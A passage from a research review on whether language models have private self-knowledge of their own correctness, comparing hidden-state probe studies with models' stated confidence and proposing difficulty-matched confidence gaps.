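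The advantage was absent in the first layers and grew starting at about layers 10 to 15, which would fit a signal that develops as the model tries to recall a fact. But when the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing. Familiar names alone therefore account for much of a probe's success, although a name can be familiar to one model and not to another.

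On mathematics problems, a model's own probe had no advantage, even where models disagreed. On MATH, it scored 0.004 to 0.011 below the best outside probe. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect, whereas success on a factual question depends on whether that model has stored the fact.

The study used one greedy answer per question, so some disagreements between models may have been close calls, which would limit how well any probe could do. A better test here would use only questions that one model gets right in all 30 attempts and the other gets wrong in all 30. These should be easier to find among factual questions than among most other kinds, since different models share few of their self-consistent errors on trivia.

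### What twenty models say about the same questions

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for private knowledge in what models say. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question correctly. The questions came from six collections covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models gave a short explanation and then answered "yes" or "no", at temperature 0.

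Models differ greatly in how readily they answer "yes", which makes their answers hard to compare. Suppose model A answers "yes" to 80 of 100 questions and model B to 40, all of which are among A's 80. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. Yet both models could rank the questions by difficulty in the same order, with B answering "yes" only to the easier ones. Moran and Whiting instead used the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how similar the underlying rankings are after allowing for the models' different thresholds for answering "yes". In this example it would be 1.

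Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to find how few underlying scales could reproduce the correlations among all the models. If every model judged questions by the same sense of difficulty, one scale would be enough. The main scale accounted for 55% of the variation on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that the models had to answer without seeing the passages, and 48% on MMLU-Pro. The next scale accounted for 29% and 17%, respectively, but they think that models which nearly always say "yes" or "no" inflate it. The evidence for a single scale is weaker on the legal questions, where the two largest scales accounted for 36% and 31%. On the mathematics and programming questions, the results were too irregular for the method to be reliable.

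The models' results also followed a common scale, so a shared sense of difficulty could have predicted success well. To check this, Moran and Whiting compared each question's position on the main confidence scale with its position on the main performance scale, first for all questions and then only for contentious ones. A question was contentious if between 10% and 90% of the models said "yes" and between 10% and 90% were right.

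| Questions | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contentious questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| MATH | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Most of the link between confidence and performance thus came from questions that were easy for nearly all models or impossible for nearly all of them. Some of the drop is expected, because removing the extremes lowers almost any correlation. To explain the whole drop on SQuAD, removing them would have to shrink the spread of questions along one of the scales by about two-thirds.

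These correlations concern the models as a group. To look for knowledge specific to one model, Moran and Whiting took every pair of models and asked whether the more confident one was also more likely to be right. If *P* is whether a model is right and *C* is whether it said "yes", this is a comparison of *P*_A − *P*_B with *C*_A − *C*_B. The covariance between the two differences, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

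cov(*P*_A, *C*_A) + cov(*P*_B, *C*_B) − cov(*P*_A, *C*_B) − cov(*P*_B, *C*_A).

The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence follows its own success, and the last two measure how well it follows the other model's success. The result is zero if each model's confidence follows the other's success as closely as it follows its own.

Moran and Whiting used a related measure, Kendall's tau, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 if the link is perfect. Its averages were small but statistically reliable: 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. Some of the link can arise without self-knowledge, because an able, confident model and a weak, cautious one will often differ in the expected direction. When they compared only models of similar accuracy, the link disappeared in every collection except MATH.

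MATH was not an exception after all. The link was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the median tau was 0.129. It was not statistically significant in pairs of the same type. When Moran and Whiting read the explanations, they found that the reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could solve it, so their confidence came from that attempt rather than from prior knowledge of their abilities. Such an attempt can still help a user, but it is unlikely to reveal a self-consistent error, because the model would probably reach its usual wrong answer and say "yes".

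Moran and Whiting also asked five models the same confidence question 20 times at temperature 1, in seven combinations of model and collection. The average "yes" rate of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own 20 judgements did in six of the seven combinations, with a mean AUROC of 0.68 against 0.62. This comparison favours the group, since averaging many models removes some of their individual mistakes. It would be fairer to compare each model with one other model, also asked 20 times.

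### Why internal activity and words give different results

Ashuach and colleagues found private knowledge of factual questions, while Moran and Whiting found none. The two results are compatible because a probe can use any information in a hidden state, including information that has little effect on what the model says. A "yes" or "no" is also a coarse measure of confidence, since a model that is 95% confident and one that is 70% confident may both say "yes".

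Moran and Whiting's data suggest that models leave some useful information out of their final "yes" or "no". On three of the six collections, a simple program that counted features of the question and of the model's explanation, such as hedging words and sentence length, predicted success better than the model's 20 judgements did. On the legal questions, the program's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model. However, the program was trained on graded answers, and an explanation may show signs of difficulty without containing any private knowledge.

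The studies also tested different models. The clear advantage in hidden states comes mainly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while many of the 20 models that Moran and Whiting asked were much larger. Researchers could remove this difference by asking the three small models for a "yes" or "no" on the questions used to test their probes. The studies already agree on mathematics, where neither found private knowledge that a model had before it attempted the problem.

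Even a clear advantage for a model's own probe would not settle whether the model has self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes two standards for self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues require a model to predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same information. Song and colleagues require it to beat any outside method that uses no more computation. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues also argue that a model predicts similar models best, and that its advantage in predicting itself is no larger than this similarity would suggest. Most of the outside models Ashuach and colleagues used came from other developers. Adding a near-copy, such as the same model after a little further training, would show how much of the own probe's advantage comes from similarity.

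Self-knowledge may also depend on what the model has to predict. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models predicted their own output behaviour better on average than other models predicted it. A model can do this by working out what it would say, without knowing whether that answer is right. For example, it could correctly predict that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia without recognising the mistake.

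### Matching questions for difficulty

The same concern applies to the confidence gap. None of these studies held difficulty constant when comparing the questions a model consistently got right with those it consistently got wrong, but researchers could do so by pairing questions of similar difficulty from the two sets.

The researcher first sorts the questions for the model under test by asking each one 30 times. Other models then answer the same questions, and the share of them that fail is the question's difficulty. Each consistently wrong question is paired with a consistently right one from the same subject that is equally hard for the other models. The matched gap is the average difference in confidence within the pairs:

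*G*(matched) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (confidence on right questionᵢ − confidence on wrong questionᵢ).

The share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half, is a matched version of AUROC.

Suppose that a model's questions divide as follows:

| Other models that fail | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Mean confidence, right | Mean confidence, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
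| 10% | 500 | 20 | 92% | 88% |
| 50% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 20 | 120 | 55% | 51% |

Mean confidence is 88.5% over the whole right set and 60.7% over the whole wrong set, so the overall gap is about 28 points. But at each level of difficulty, the gap is only 4 points. The other 24 points arise because the wrong set contains more questions that are hard for models in general.

The difficulty score must exclude the model under test. In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, the problem gives √(*x* + 2) = 2 and asks for (*x* + 2)². Its difficulty is listed as 0.125, or one failure among eight models. Qwen3-8B was one of the eight and got it wrong, so the other seven must have solved it, and the difficulty score for testing Qwen should be zero. If the model under test were included, each of its errors would add 12.5 points to that question's difficulty, and the researcher would then match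 the question with ones that are harder for other models.

The example also shows why one attempt is not enough to classify a question. Qwen3-8B chose the right option on all seven reworded versions of the problem, so the problem is not one that Qwen consistently gets wrong.

A difficulty score from a few models is imprecise. Bao and colleagues divided their eight models into two groups of four, and the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one collection of mathematics problems but only 0.52 on another. If *r* is the correlation between the two groups, a standard formula estimates the reliability of all eight models' combined ranking as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which gives 0.92 and 0.68. Reaching 0.9 on the second collection would take about 33 similar models. Asking each model every question several times would also help, since one lucky answer can change a question's score.

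If the difficulty score is imprecise, matching on it doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty from the matched gap. The consistently wrong questions come from a harder group, so one that looks easy is more likely than its partner to look that way because of a few lucky answers. On average, the consistently wrong questions will still be slightly harder than their partners, so the matched gap will tend to overstate self-knowledge.

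If the comparison models are all much stronger than the model under test, they will solve nearly everything, and the score will hardly distinguish one question from another. Models of similar ability from several developers should work better.

Some questions will have no partner. In the table, the model consistently gets 120 of the hardest questions wrong and only 20 right. If the researcher uses each correctly answered question once, there are 20 pairs at that level and 100 in total, which leaves out half of the questions the model consistently gets wrong. The result then applies mainly to easy and moderately hard questions. Reusing the correctly answered questions would keep every error, but 20 questions would determine most of the result.

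Questions that are equally hard can still differ in how consistently a model answers them. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence mostly follows output consistency on unfamiliar subjects, so a confidence gap between right and wrong answers matched on difficulty could still appear because the right answers are slightly more consistent. The researcher therefore has to match the pairs on consistency too, measured with a separate batch of answers. The most useful pairs would each match a self-consistent error that most other models avoid with an equally consistent right answer to a question that is just as easy for those models.
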